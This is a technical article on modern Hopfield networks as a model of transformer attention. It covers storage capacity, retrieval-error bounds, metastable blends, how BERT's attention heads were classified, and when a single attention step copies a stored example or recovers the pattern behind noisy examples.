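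The guaranteed number of patterns grows exponentially with the dimension, but the growth rate alone doesn't determine the number at any particular dimension. With 750 dimensions instead of 75, and patterns lengthened in proportion to $\sqrt{d-1}$, the same formula guarantees more than $10^{22}$ patterns. *CLOOB* (2021), which describes a method for learning from image-caption pairs, cites the theorem to justify retrieval among hundreds of thousands of vectors. This justification is sound if the dimension is large enough, as the paper says, but the two settings it reprints are the ones that guarantee 7 and 11 patterns.

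An exponential memory's capacity is the number of patterns it can keep distinct. A high capacity doesn't make the memory compact, because it stores every pattern separately. *Mnemosyne* (2023) points out that the computing time for a lookup therefore grows in proportion to the number of stored patterns.

### Separation and the retrieval error

For patterns that aren't random, the useful quantity is separation, which measures how much better a pattern matches itself than it matches its nearest rival:

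$$\Delta_i=x_i\cdot x_i-\max_{j\neq i}\,x_i\cdot x_j$$

If all patterns have the same length, this is half the squared distance to the closest other pattern.

Suppose the cue is exactly $x_i$. Every rival's match score is at least $\Delta_i$ lower, so its softmax weight is at most $e^{-\beta\Delta_i}$. All $p-1$ rivals together get at most $p-1$ times that. No rival is farther from $x_i$ than $2M$, where $M$ is the length of the longest pattern, so the output can miss $x_i$ by at most $2M(p-1)e^{-\beta\Delta_i}$. An imperfect cue can raise a rival's score and lower the right one, which reduces the margin. The general bound is

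$$\|q_{\text{new}}-x_i\|\le 2M(p-1)\,e^{-\beta(\Delta_i-2rM)}$$

where $r$ is the distance from $x_i$ to the cue or to the nearby resting state, whichever is larger.

The error falls exponentially as separation grows and rises in proportion to the number of patterns, so storing ten times as many patterns with the same accuracy requires only $2.3/\beta$ more separation.

The bound can be very loose. In the earlier example with the patterns $(1,0)$, $(0.8,0.6)$ and $(-1,0)$, the separation of $(1,0)$ is 0.2. At $\beta=20$ and with a perfect cue, the bound is 0.07 and the actual error is 0.01. For the cue $(0.9,0.1)$, $r$ is 0.14, so the exponent turns positive and the bound is about 21, although the error can't exceed 2 because no two of these patterns are farther apart than that. The actual error is 0.05. Retrieval can therefore be accurate even when the separation is too small for the bound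 to guarantee it.

Santos and colleagues replace the softmax with a function that can set weights to zero, which also helps here. *On Sparse Modern Hopfield Model* (Hu, Yang and colleagues, 2023) proves a tighter error bound for one such memory and shows that its capacity stays exponential.

### Typical capacity and basins of attraction

The memory may hold more than the guaranteed 11 patterns. Lucibello and Mézard (2023), in *The Exponential Capacity of Dense Associative Memories*, calculated the limit for large $d$ with methods from statistical physics. They write the number of patterns as $e^{\alpha d}$ and split the sum inside the log-sum-exp into the right pattern's term and the terms for all the other patterns. The second part has the same form as the random energy model, which describes a system whose energy levels are independent random numbers and which physicists solved in the 1980s.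 Both parts grow exponentially with $d$, so the one with the larger exponent dominates. If that is the right pattern's term, the energy near the pattern is a simple bowl and one update reaches the bottom; otherwise, the memory can't retrieve the pattern.

For random patterns of equal length, the switch happens at the same $\alpha$ for retrieving a typical pattern as for retrieving all of them. With $\beta=1$ and patterns of length $\sqrt d$, the formula gives $\alpha\approx0.62$. At 75 dimensions that would be about $10^{20}$ patterns, while the guarantee covers only 11. The formula is exact only in the limit, but simulations of small networks roughly agree with it. The gap between the formula and the guarantee comes largely from the guarantee's proof, which treats every other pattern as if it were as close as the closest one.

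Patterns with Gaussian entries vary in length, so the two criteria give different capacities. At large $\beta$, a typical pattern is retrievable up to $\alpha=0.5$, but Lucibello and Mézard could show that all patterns are retrievable only for $\alpha$ up to about 0.17.

A memory also has to work from imperfect cues. The set of starting points that lead to a pattern is its basin of attraction. Lucibello and Mézard measure its size by the largest angle between a random cue and the pattern at which one update still succeeds. Raising $\beta$ widens this angle until the cue is as close to another stored pattern as to the right one, after which raising it further makes no difference. Basins are very wide when the memory is far from full. With 1,000 patterns in 1,000 dimensions and a fixed $\beta$, the angle is about 83 degrees, so a cue almost perpendicular to the pattern still retrieves it.

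The theorem in *Hopfield Networks is All You Need* guarantees much less. Its spheres have a radius of $1/(\beta pM)$, which is 0.001 for $p=1{,}000$ keys of length $M=8$ and $\beta=1/8$.

For binary networks, the loss of capacity from wider basins is known more precisely. The table shows the factor by which capacity grows with each added unit, for cues with different shares of their units flipped. The left column follows from the proof by Demircigil and colleagues and applies when every pattern must be retrievable. The right column comes from Albanese and colleagues, who require only that a given pattern be retrievable and treat the crosstalk as Gaussian.

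| Share of units flipped | Every pattern | A given pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.41 | 1.96 |
| 10% | 1.20 | 1.64 |
| 25% | 1.07 | 1.21 |
| 33% | 1.03 | 1.00 |

For 100 units and 25% damage, a factor of 1.07 still gives about 700 patterns. Albanese and colleagues find that exponential growth stops at about 33% damage. In the older proof it continues up to 50%, though it slows as damage increases. The earlier cutoff probably results from the Gaussian approximation, which gives too much influence to rare close rivals. In Albanese and colleagues' simulation, a network of 22 units retrieved patterns almost perfectly while storing about 140,000 of them, or one in every 30 of its possible states.

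The same trade-off applies to real-valued patterns. For random patterns of length 1 and a very large $\beta$, a bound on the number of patterns in *Kernel Memory Networks* (2022) grows roughly as $e^{d/4}$ for perfect cues, but only as $e^{d/16}$ if cues may lie up to 0.5 away. All these figures describe a single update or rest on bounds. *Transient dynamics of associative memory models* (2025) says that following a damaged cue through many updates is still an open problem for exponential memories.

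### The keys of a trained head

A trained attention head stores the keys of the current context, so the number of patterns is the number of tokens it can attend to. We can use capacity theory to determine whether a query can single out one pattern.

The scaling factor $1/\sqrt{d_k}$ greatly reduces capacity. In the earlier example of a head with keys of 64 numbers, $\beta=1/8$ and the keys have a length of about 8. The capacity guaranteed by the theorem in *Hopfield Networks is All You Need* is then 0.3 patterns, so the theorem guarantees nothing. The physics calculation gives a more informative estimate. A query equal to one of the keys has a scaled match score of 8 with that key and around zero with unrelated keys. The right key therefore contributes $e^8$, or about 3,000, to the softmax, and the others contribute one or two each, so their combined contribution matches the right key's once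 there are a few thousand of them. In general, Lucibello and Mézard find that with this scaling, capacity grows as $e^{\sqrt d}$ instead of $e^{d}$.

*Attention over noisy examples* (Alemanno, 2026) uses a head of this size with about 10,000 keys as a realistic case. Such a head would be slightly past the limit. Training can move the limit by lengthening queries and keys.

These numbers assume random keys, but real keys are not random. If a name occurs five times in a prompt, its five keys may be nearly identical and so have almost no separation. Keys can also share a large common component. Lucibello and Mézard left structured patterns to future work.

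Learned projections can undo some of this. For example, the token vectors $(10,1)$ and $(10,-1)$ point in almost the same direction, with a cosine of 0.98. A key matrix that drops the first coordinate turns them into $1$ and $-1$, which point in opposite directions. The appendix of *Hopfield Networks is All You Need* likewise proves a far higher capacity for deliberately placed patterns than for random ones. But a projection can't separate tokens with identical vectors, and one that separates names may merge dates.

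The retrieval-error bound does not assume randomness, so it applies to a trained head if one measures the separation of its actual keys. But separation compares a key with itself, and a head's query comes from a different matrix and need not resemble any key. A better measure is the margin $m$ by which the query's best match score beats the next one. By the same argument as before, the best key gets a weight of at least

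$$\frac{1}{1+(p-1)e^{-\beta m}}$$

With 1,000 keys, a scaled margin $\beta m$ of 11.5 guarantees 99% of the weight, and with a million keys, 18.4 is enough. In practice, exponential capacity means that a head needs a margin only about 60% larger for a context a thousand times longer.

### Capacity and memorized training data

The exponential capacity theorems count keys in the context memory, which the model computes anew for every input, so they don't show that transformers can memorize enormous amounts of training data. A head that can tell a million keys apart may have memorized nothing about any of them. What a model keeps from training is in its weights, where capacity follows different laws. For a single $d\times d$ matrix used as a linear memory, *Factual recall in linear associative memories* (2026) derives a capacity limit that grows slightly more slowly than $d^2$, the number of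 weights.

Even for weight memory, capacity is an upper limit on what a model could hold, not a measurement of what it does hold. If there are more possible answers than the model has room for, this limit can rule out the hypothesis that it stores every answer separately. But a model with room for every two-step answer might still compute them from single facts, so a high limit doesn't show whether it stores or computes them.

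## When the memory returns a blend: metastable states

*Hopfield Networks is All You Need* distinguishes three kinds of state in which the memory can come to rest. A stored pattern that is well separated from all others has its own resting state close to it. When a few patterns resemble each other and differ from everything else, there is a resting state near their average, which the paper calls a metastable state. Even a cue that exactly equals one of these patterns leads there. When no pattern is well separated from the rest, every cue leads to a state near the average of all the patterns.

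### Running the example to rest

The earlier example had three stored patterns, $(1,0)$, $(0.8,0.6)$ and $(-1,0)$, and the query $(0.9,0.1)$. It stopped after one update. Repeating the update until nothing changes gives these results:

| $\beta$ | Weights after one update | Weights at rest | Resting state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.426, 0.401, 0.173 | 0.375, 0.384, 0.241 | (0.44, 0.23) |
| 5 | 0.646, 0.354, < 0.001 | 0.500, 0.500, < 0.001 | (0.90, 0.30) |
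| 20 | 0.917, 0.083, < 0.001 | 0.979, 0.021, < 0.001 | (0.996, 0.013) |

At $\beta=0.5$ the memory blends all three patterns and ends in the same state whatever the query. If two copies of the memory start from slightly different states, one update multiplies the distance between them by at most $\beta$ times the variance of the patterns, measured along the direction in which they vary most. No two patterns are more than 2 apart, so this variance can't exceed 1. Each update therefore at least halves the distance between the copies, and they converge to the same state. Because that state doesn't depend on the query, the second pattern now has slightly more weight than the first, although the first matched the query better.

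At $\beta=5$, the state settles on the midpoint between the first two patterns. The first pattern's weight drops from 0.646 to 0.572 and then to 0.536, so its lead over an even split halves each time. A cue of exactly $(1,0)$ ends at the same midpoint, but a cue near $(-1,0)$ stays there because that pattern has no close neighbor. So the same memory at the same $\beta$ blends two patterns and retrieves the third almost perfectly. At $\beta=20$, the query leads to a state 0.013 away from $(1,0)$.

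The effect of a blend on an attention head's output depends on the values. With the values 10, 20 and 30 from before, the midpoint of the first two keys would give 15, which is neither pattern's value. But if both keys had the value 10, the output would be 10, and the blend would do no harm. Five mentions of the same name in a prompt may work like this, if their values are as similar as their keys.

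"Metastable" is a slightly misleading word for these blends. In physics, it usually describes a local energy minimum that is not the lowest one, so random disturbances eventually knock the system out of it. *Hopfield Networks as Models of Emergent Function in Biology* (2025) uses it in this sense for stored patterns that are still local minima but no longer global ones. In the example at $\beta=5$, the blend has an energy of 0.131, while the accurately retrieved pattern, near $(-1,0)$, has an energy of 0.220, so the retrieved pattern is the metastable one by the physics definition. *Mixed memories in Hopfield networks* (2025), which studies networks with binary units, describes blends as fixed points when the updates are deterministic and as metastable states when they are noisy. It also notes that blends far outnumber stored patterns.

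### When a blend splits

For two patterns of equal length, we can calculate exactly when the blend gives way to separate memories. Let $D$ be the distance between patterns $x_1$ and $x_2$, and let $w$ be the current weight on $x_1$, so that the state is $wx_1+(1-w)x_2$. Because the patterns have equal length, the midpoint matches both equally well, and the difference between the two match scores is

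$$x_1\cdot q-x_2\cdot q=\left(w-\tfrac12\right)D^2$$

A softmax over two scores depends only on their difference, so the next weight is

$$w_{\text{new}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta D^2(w-1/2)}}$$

A weight of exactly $1/2$ reproduces itself, so the midpoint is a stationary point at every $\beta$. What changes is its stability. The slope of the right-hand side at $w=1/2$ is $\beta D^2/4$, and each update multiplies a small lead by this factor. If the factor is below 1, the lead dies out and the memory returns to the midpoint. If it is above 1, the lead grows until the state is close to one pattern. The two patterns therefore become separate memories when

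$$\beta D^2>4$$

The squared distance between $(1,0)$ and $(0.8,0.6)$ is $0.2^2+0.6^2=0.4$, so their blend splits at $\beta=10$. The third pattern is too far away to matter here. The factor is 0.5 at $\beta=5$, which explains the halving, and 2 at $\beta=20$. Above the threshold, the midpoint becomes a saddle point of the kind the convergence theorem doesn't rule out.

In *Exploring the Temperature-Dependent Phase Transition in Modern Hopfield Networks*, Koulischer, Goemaere and colleagues (2023) write the same condition as $\beta\|x\|^2(1-\cos\theta)>2$, where $\theta$ is the angle between the patterns. They call the left-hand side the effective inverse temperature. It equals $\beta$ times the separation, so doubling the length of every pattern has the same effect as quadrupling $\beta$. For the earlier attention head, with $\beta=1/8$ and keys of length 8, the condition becomes $\cos\theta<0.75$,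 so two keys less than about 41 degrees apart would share one resting state.

### Groups within larger memories

With more patterns, the memory can go through several splits as $\beta$ rises. Schimmenti and Ciarchi (2026), in *A Bifurcation Theory for the Equilibria of Modern Hopfield Networks*, derive a condition for the first one. If the patterns are centered, meaning that they average to zero, the blend of everything is a resting state, and it loses its stability when

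$$\beta\times(\text{largest variance of the patterns along any direction})>1$$

Two patterns at a distance $D$ have a variance of $D^2/4$ along the line between them, so the formula reduces to the earlier rule. When the patterns aren't centered, the formula is only an estimate. It gives 1.2 for the three-pattern example, but running the updates shows that $(-1,0)$ gets its own resting state only somewhere between $\beta=1.5$ and $\beta=2$. *Associative Memory and Generative Diffusion in the Zero-noise Limit* (2025) shows new resting states appearing one after another as $\beta$ increases for a similar set of three patterns in the plane.

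As $\beta$ rises, the overall blend can first split into smaller blends of similar patterns. Suppose unit-length patterns come in pairs, with a cosine of 0.9 within a pair and 0.1 between pairs. By the two-pattern rule, two patterns from different pairs separate at a $\beta$ of about 2.2, while two from the same pair separate at 20. So over a wide range of $\beta$, the memory separates the pairs but not the members of each pair. In simulations, Schimmenti and Ciarchi found two such transitions when the blocks of similar patterns were large, but only one when the blocks were small. Random patterns, which form no groups, went straight from the overall blend to single patterns.

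They also tested real data. Handwritten digits, compressed by a neural network, behaved much like random patterns, with few clear intermediate groups. Gene-activity profiles of blood cells split in stages that followed the family tree of blood cell development. So a metastable state can carry useful information, since it is a kind of category formed by similarities among the stored patterns.

The overall blend can also be stable whether or not single patterns are retrievable. Koulischer and colleagues describe the single-pattern minima as appearing when the blend becomes unstable, but this holds only for two patterns. For ten equidistant patterns, their equations imply that single-pattern states appear at an effective inverse temperature of about 4.6, while the blend stays stable up to 10. For a thousand patterns, the two thresholds are about 10 and 1,000. Between the thresholds, the outcome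 depends on the cue, since a cue close to a pattern retrieves that pattern and a vague cue returns the average of all of them.

### Memories that can ignore patterns completely

A softmax gives every pattern some weight, so it always blends a little. The sparse memories of Hu and colleagues replace it with sparsemax, which subtracts a threshold $\tau$ from each scaled score $s_i$ and sets negative results to zero:

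$$w_i=\max(0,\,s_i-\tau)$$

The threshold is the value that makes the weights add up to one. In the three-pattern example at $\beta=5$, the scaled scores are 4.5, 3.9 and −4.5, and a threshold of 3.7 turns them into weights of 0.8, 0.2 and exactly 0. Sparsemax gives all the weight to the best match once its scaled score leads the second by at least 1. At $\beta=20$ the lead is 2.4, so the memory returns exactly $(1,0)$ in one update.

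Santos and colleagues prove when this happens in general. They study a family of functions called entmax, with a parameter $\alpha$ that equals 1 for softmax and 2 for sparsemax. A pattern is an exact resting state if and only if its separation satisfies

$$\Delta_i\ge\frac{1}{(\alpha-1)\beta}$$

provided that it isn't itself a blend of the other patterns. As $\alpha$ approaches 1 the required separation grows without limit, which fits the fact that softmax never retrieves a pattern exactly. For sparsemax it is $1/\beta$. The separation of $(1,0)$ is 0.2, so sparsemax can store it from $\beta=5$ upward, whereas softmax needs a $\beta$ above 10 even to retrieve it approximately. At $\beta=8$ the two functions disagree completely about the query $(0.9,0.1)$: softmax ends at the midpoint of the first two patterns, and sparsemax reaches $(1,0)$ in two updates. Santos and colleagues prove that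 the number of patterns a sparse memory can retrieve exactly still grows exponentially with the dimension.

They also build memories designed to return groups of patterns, so a blend in these memories is not a failure to find the right pattern. One version is designed to favor mixtures of exactly $k$ patterns, and another to favor patterns that are next to each other in a stored sequence. Under similar separation conditions, these memories retrieve the chosen group exactly.

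### How *Hopfield Networks is All You Need* classified BERT's heads

"Hopfield Networks is All You Need" (2020) applies these ideas to the attention heads of BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018 and that reads a whole passage at once instead of predicting it from left to right. For each query, the paper sorts the softmax weights from largest to smallest and counts how many it takes to reach a total of 0.90. It calls this number $k$ and treats it as the size of the metastable state. In the three-pattern example, $k$ after one update is 3 at $\beta=0.5$, 2 at $\beta=5$ and 1 at $\beta=20$.

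They then took the median of $k$ over many text sequences and sorted the heads into four classes, where $N$ is the number of tokens:

| Class | Median $k$ | For $N=512$ | Where it was common in BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| I: very large blend | Above $N/2$ | More than 256 | First layer |
| II: large blend | $N/8$ to $N/2$ | 65–256 | Layers 3–5 |
| III: medium blend | $N/32$ to $N/8$ | 17–64 | Last layers |
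| IV: small blend or single pattern | Up to $N/32$ | 16 or fewer | Layers 6–8 |

BERT's heads thus averaged broadly in the early layers, became most selective in the middle layers and then broadened again somewhat. The paper hypothesized that the class III heads near the end collect the information needed for the task. In a smaller BERT trained for the paper, many heads in the middle layers switched to class IV after about 9,000 to 10,000 training steps, around the time the model's error dropped sharply, and hardly changed afterwards. The paper left open whether the switch helped the model or was a harmful side effect.

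The classes describe how widely a head spreads its weights. Interpreting them as types of memory retrieval also requires that the head reached a resting state, which $k$ cannot show because a transformer layer runs each head only once. For example, with the query $(2,-1)$ in the three-pattern memory at $\beta=5$, one update puts 99% of the weight on $(1,0)$, so $k=1$ and the head looks like it retrieved a single pattern. Further updates would bring the state to the midpoint, where $k=2$. A long query can therefore produce sharp attention between keys that the memory cannot separate.

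The cut-offs also depend on the length of the text. With 100,000 tokens, a head that spreads its weight evenly over 3,000 of them would still be in class IV, the class for small blends and single patterns.

### Attention concentration in newer models

Most later studies measure concentration by entropy, $-\sum_i w_i\ln w_i$, which is zero if one token gets all the weight and $\ln N$ if all $N$ tokens share it equally. *Not All Tokens Learn Alike* (2026) divides this entropy by $\ln N$ so that texts of different lengths are comparable. *Deconstructing Attention* (2025) also uses the square root of the sum of squared weights, which is larger for more concentrated attention.

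Entropy and $k$ can rank the same two heads in opposite orders. Suppose one head puts 91% of its weight on one token and spreads the rest evenly over a thousand others, while a second head splits its weight equally between two tokens. The first has the smaller $k$, 1 against 2, but the higher entropy, 0.92 against 0.69. This happens because $k$ ignores the last tenth of the weight, so it leaves out the long tail that raises the first head's entropy.

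The first token causes a larger problem in current language models. Many heads attend heavily to it even though it contributes little to their output, a pattern called an attention sink. *Contribution Weights* (Cunningham and Cirone, 2026) illustrates this with two randomly chosen heads of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. A head with an attention sink can have low entropy and a small $k$ mainly because it attends to a token that adds little to its output.

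Cunningham and Cirone measure a token's contribution by multiplying its attention weight by the relative length of its value vector and by how closely that vector's direction matches the output's. They compared four measures, including this one and raw attention weights, on four open models by removing the tokens each measure ranked as most important and checking how much worse the models predicted text. Removing the tokens with the highest contribution did the most damage, and raw attention weights were the worst guide. Anyone who wants to know what a head retrieved should therefore look at the values as well as the weights.

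Some heads have no single typical level of concentration. *From Rigid to Dynamic* (2026) describes "rigid" heads in long-context models, whose entropy stays close to zero for every query, and "dynamic" heads, whose entropy varies from query to query. A median such as the one used for BERT would hide a dynamic head's variation.

The pattern of attention across layers also varies between models. In *A Systematic Study of Small Language Models on Abstract Reasoning Tasks* (2026), attention became more concentrated with depth in the selected models that process their whole input with self-attention, without the late broadening seen in BERT. That comparison covers only a few cases, and according to the paper, lower entropy does not "identify the attended content or imply better task performance".

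Choraria, Gerogiannis and colleagues (2026), in *Context-Gated Associative Retrieval*, measured a different kind of narrowing. At each layer of Llama-3-8B, they translated the residual stream into probabilities for output tokens and calculated the effective number of candidate tokens. Without examples in the prompt, the probabilities stayed broad. With worked examples of a sentiment-classification task, they concentrated on the possible labels in later layers. This is evidence that context narrows the set of candidate answers, but it measures the model's predictions, not the weights of any head, so a small number of candidate tokens doesn't imply a small $k$.

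### Why sharp attention doesn't mean recall

Whether an attention head is sharp or diffuse doesn't reliably indicate whether it is recalling or reasoning. A single-pattern state resembles looking up a fact, and a blend resembles combining several facts, but it is easy to construct examples of sharp heads used in reasoning and diffuse heads used in recall.

In the question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, suppose that early layers have stored Texas at the position of "Dallas" and a later head puts 99% of its weight there. This head has $k=1$, but it retrieves an intermediate result, and the answer is compositional. *Hopfield Networks is All You Need* lists intermediate results among the things its memory layers could store.

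Refining $k$ or entropy would not fix this, because both depend only on the attention weights. Replacing the value vectors would leave every weight unchanged.

In the other direction, a head that gives each of 512 tokens the same weight needs 461 of them to reach a total of 0.90, which puts it in class I. Its weights are the same for every text, so it can't be selecting facts that belong together. The analysis of BERT led to a similar conclusion about the heads in the early layers, and the authors proposed replacing them with heads that need less compute, whose weights follow a bell curve over positions regardless of the tokens. A later layer could use such an average as part of an inference, but it could just as well use it to recall something. Recall may not need a sharp head, since an MLP layer that supplies "Paris" for the Eiffel Tower does so at a single position, without any attention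 weights.

Researchers who use attention concentration as a signal have not settled whether to favor broad or narrow attention. *Attention-Guided Layer Selection for Contrastive Decoding in Large Language Models* (2026), which seeks the best layer for a method that contrasts predictions from different layers, tests both the layer with the highest entropy (broad attention) and the layer with the lowest (narrow attention). Both choices are plausible, since broad attention might draw on more of the context and narrow attention might rely on specific evidence. A blend can also be a useful generalization from similar examples.

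The counterexamples show that there is no general rule, but attention could still be sharper on average when a particular model recalls than when it combines facts. Before using sharpness as a test, a researcher would have to establish this correlation on questions where interventions had already shown whether the model was recalling or combining facts, and check that prompt length or attention sinks didn't explain it.

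## When one attention step copies an example and when it generalizes

In the examples so far, the ideal output was one of the stored patterns. Suppose instead that a memory holds sixteen smudged copies of a picture, but not the picture itself. The closest copy still has its smudges, while a blend of the sixteen can be nearly clean because each copy is smudged in different places. Alemanno calculated when a single attention step returns a copy and when it recovers the original.

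### Noisy examples of a hidden pattern

The calculation starts from $K$ archetypes, random patterns of $N$ units that are each $+1$ or $-1$. The network stores only $M$ noisy examples of each archetype, not the archetypes themselves. Each unit of an example matches its archetype with probability $(1+r)/2$. The examples serve as both keys and values, without labels to show which ones share an archetype. The query is another noisy example, not among the keys. One update averages the stored examples with softmax weights and then takes the sign of each unit, a step that ordinary attention heads lack.

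With labels, one could estimate an archetype by a majority vote of its examples at every unit. The average of $M$ examples points in the right direction with strength $r$, and its variance is $(1-r^2)/M$. The vote therefore depends on the ratio of noise to squared signal:

$$\rho=\frac{1-r^2}{Mr^2}$$

Alemanno calls this ratio the dataset entropy, which is unrelated to the entropy of attention weights. For reasonably large $M$, the vote is correct for a given unit with probability $\frac12[1+\mathrm{erf}(1/\sqrt{2\rho})]$, where erf is the error function, which gives areas under the bell curve. This probability is about 99% for $\rho=0.2$ and 84% for $\rho=1$.

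How close the attention step comes to this vote depends on two properties of its weights. One is the weight on the correct class, $W$, which is the total weight of all examples of the query's archetype. The other is the effective number of examples pooled within that class:

$$M_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\left(\sum_a w_a\right)^2}{\sum_a w_a^2}$$

Here $a$ runs over the examples of the query's archetype. $M_{\text{eff}}$ is 16 if all sixteen examples have equal weight and 1 if one example has all the weight.

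The attention step then works as a weighted majority vote. Its accuracy follows the same formula, with $\rho$ replaced by

$$\rho_{\text{eff}}\approx\frac{1-r^2}{M_{\text{eff}}\,r^2}+\frac{1+\rho}{K-1}\left(\frac{1-W}{W}\right)^2$$

The first term is the noise left after pooling, and the second is crosstalk from the other archetypes. This version leaves out a small bias toward the query, which matters only when there are very many archetypes.

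### From crosstalk to copying

One of Alemanno's simulated settings has 1,000 units, 100 archetypes with 16 examples each, and $\rho=0.2$. This makes $r$ about 0.49, so a typical example, including the query, has 74% of its units right. The table shows what happens as β rises. The weights, the pooled numbers and the accuracy in the first row follow from the formulas, and the other accuracies come from simulations.

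| β | Weight on the correct class | Examples pooled | Units correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | 1% | 16 | 54% |
| 0.013 | 19% | About 14 | 93% |
| 0.019 | 49% | About 12 | 96% |
| Above 0.2 | Nearly 100% | Fewer than 2 | 77% |

Near $\beta=0$ the softmax hardly distinguishes between archetypes, and crosstalk obscures the answer. At intermediate β the step pools most of the correct examples and recovers a pattern that was not among the training examples. At large β it puts nearly all its weight on the training example closest to the query and copies it, including its flaws.

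The best result comes when half the attention weight is still on the wrong examples. These do little harm because there are 1,584 of them, from 99 unrelated archetypes, and their contributions to any given unit mostly cancel. Raising β would remove the remaining crosstalk, but it would also pool fewer correct examples.

Both edges of this window follow from the match scores. An example of the right archetype has an average dot product of $Nr^2$ with the query, while other examples average about zero. Each correct example thus gets roughly $e^{\beta Nr^2}$ times the weight of a wrong one, and $(1-W)/W$ is about $(K-1)e^{-\beta Nr^2}$. Putting this into the crosstalk term and setting the term equal to $\rho$ gives the lower edge:

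$$\beta_{\text{lo}}=\frac{\ln\left[(K-1)(1+\rho)/\rho\right]}{2Nr^2}$$

The upper edge depends on how much the match scores vary among the correct examples. Their standard deviation is $\sqrt{N(1-r^2)}$, and the highest of $M$ such scores lies about $\sqrt{2\ln M}$ standard deviations above the mean. The random energy model, which also appears in the capacity calculation of Lucibello and Mézard, then puts the start of condensation at

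$$\beta_{\text{hi}}=\frac{\sqrt{2\ln M}}{\sqrt{N(1-r^2)}}$$

In the example, the edges are at β = 0.013 and β = 0.085. The change at the upper edge is gradual, because the step still pools three or four examples there and returns an exact copy only when β is more than twice as large.

The lower edge falls roughly as $1/N$ and the upper edge as $1/\sqrt N$, where $N$ is the number of units, so the window is proportionally wider in larger networks. With a tenth as many archetypes as units, the upper edge is four times the lower one at $N=250$ and ten times at $N=4{,}000$.

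The number of archetypes matters little inside the window. In simulations with 4,000 units and $\rho=0.25$, attention got about 95% of units right with any number of archetypes up to 2,000. With 2,000 archetypes, a quadratic Hopfield network got only 69% right, even though it had the advantage of storing labeled class averages. Attention can still learn only a limited number of archetypes from examples. That number grows as $e^{c\sqrt N}$, more slowly than the number of patterns it can store as an exponential memory, which grows as $e^{\alpha N}$.

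### Handwritten digits and clothing

Alemanno repeated the experiment with MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing), because the examples in real categories aren't independent noisy copies of one original. The keys were 256 black-and-white training images from each of ten classes, and the queries were test images. The weights were computed without labels, and the predicted class was the one whose examples received the most total weight.

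As β increased, the effective number of examples fell almost as the theory predicts on MNIST, but more slowly on Fashion-MNIST. At one Fashion-MNIST setting where the theory predicts about 4 examples, the step pooled about 28. Clothing queries tend to have many nearly equivalent closest matches, and a softmax spreads its weight across examples with almost equal scores.

Classification was most accurate beyond the condensation edge, at 90% on MNIST and 80% on Fashion-MNIST. The effective number of examples there was two or three for MNIST and about ten for Fashion-MNIST. Comparing each query with a majority-vote prototype of every class gave 71% and 62%. People write sevens in several ways, so an average of the few most similar to the query works better than an average of all of them. But the output most resembled the class prototype at a lower β, inside the window. The best temperature for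 generalization therefore depends on whether the goal is to recover the class average or to classify a new image.

The digits also show why condensed weights, which $M_{\text{eff}}$ measures, differ from a memorized output. Suppose two examples have weights of 0.6 and 0.4. $M_{\text{eff}}$ is 1.9, but the heavier example outweighs the other at every pixel, so the output is an exact copy of it. With three examples weighted 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, $M_{\text{eff}}$ is 2.9, and the output takes the majority value at each pixel, so it may match none of the three images. Detecting a copy therefore requires comparing the output with the stored examples. Even an exact copy can lead to a correct label for an image the network has never seen.

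Alemanno also trained such a head instead of setting its keys by hand. The head had one learnable slot per training example and was trained to reconstruct each example from a corrupted version, without labels. The slots ended up close to the examples, but the learned β was near the condensation edge, 2.4 to 10 times the value that best recovers the archetypes. Resetting β by hand removed almost all of the resulting loss in accuracy. Choosing the new value required knowing the archetypes, so this isn't a practical training method, but it shows that the stored content was adequate and β was too high. The training task favored a high β because the best way to reconstruct an example is to attend to its own slot.

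### Learning to denoise from context

Smart and colleagues trained attention to remove noise from a vector. Each prompt contains 500 clean vectors of 16 numbers from the same source, and a query made by adding Gaussian noise to another vector from that source. The model has to estimate the clean version of the query, which is not in the prompt, so the task doesn't reward copying. Because the source changes from prompt to prompt, the model must infer it from the context.

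They used three kinds of source and derived the Bayes-optimal answer for each, which is the one with the smallest expected squared error.

| Source of the clean vectors | Best answer |
|---|---|
| A random 8-dimensional subspace | Project the query onto the subspace, then shrink it |
| A sphere in a random subspace | Project the query onto the subspace, then move it along its direction to a point inside the sphere |
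| Eight tight clusters | Average the cluster centers, with softmax weights |

In the subspace task, the noise had variance 1 and the clean vectors had variance 2 along each direction of the subspace, so the best shrinkage factor is $2/(2+1)$, or two thirds. The noisy query has an expected squared error of 16 if left unchanged, and the best estimate reduces it to 5.3. The remaining error is unavoidable because noise within the subspace can't be distinguished from real variation.

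One attention layer can compute these answers, at least approximately. Smart and colleagues prove that if the clean vectors all lie on a sphere around the origin, softmax attention approaches the best answer as the context grows. For this, the value matrix is the identity, which leaves vectors unchanged, and the combined query-key matrix is the identity multiplied by $1/\sigma^2$, where $\sigma^2$ is the noise variance. The subspace task needs linear attention, which skips the softmax, but softmax attention with a very small β approximates it.

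Training from random weights led to nearly the same solutions. The learned matrices were close to multiples of the identity, and their errors were near the theoretical minimum. For linear attention in the subspace task, the product of the two multiples was 0.327, close to the optimum of 1/3. In the cluster task, the learned β was about 5, while the theory for infinitely tight clusters gives 10. Many combinations of scales perform almost equally well, so a trained head's β isn't a reliable estimate of the noise in its training data.

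Alemanno's trained head learned to memorize and this one learned to generalize, although both use the same operation, probably because their training targets differed. His head was trained to reproduce examples that it could store in its own slots, while this one was trained to estimate vectors that were missing from its context.

### Stopping after one step

The trained denoising layer makes only one memory update. Smart and colleagues show how continuing to a resting state can make the answer worse.

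The illustration uses clean vectors on a circle of radius 1 and noise with variance 10, so β is 0.1. If the context covers the circle evenly and the query lies at distance 3 from the center, one update gives an answer at distance 0.15, in the same direction as the query. This is the best estimate, because with so much noise the query gives little information about where on the circle the original vector was. A second update shrinks the distance to about 0.007, and further updates approach the center whatever the query was. In a real sample of 20 vectors, the updates settle slightly off-center, at a point that still doesn't depend on the query.

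The first update is correct because β matches the noise in the query. The second update wrongly treats the resulting estimate as a new observation with the same amount of noise. The energy function doesn't prevent this error, because the energy keeps falling while the estimate gets worse.

Alemanno found that iteration can also fail in the opposite way. He repeated the update until the state stopped changing, using 4,000 units, 800 archetypes (a load of 0.2) and 16 examples of each. When the dataset entropy was below about 0.06, which requires examples with at least 86% of their units right, the update left the archetype unchanged, and the network retrieved it exactly. With noisier examples, the network ended on a training example. At a dataset entropy of 0.25, one update got about 95% of the units right, but the final state was a training example with about 72% right. The first update builds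 a state from the examples with the most weight. That state matches those examples better, so their weights can grow further at the next update.

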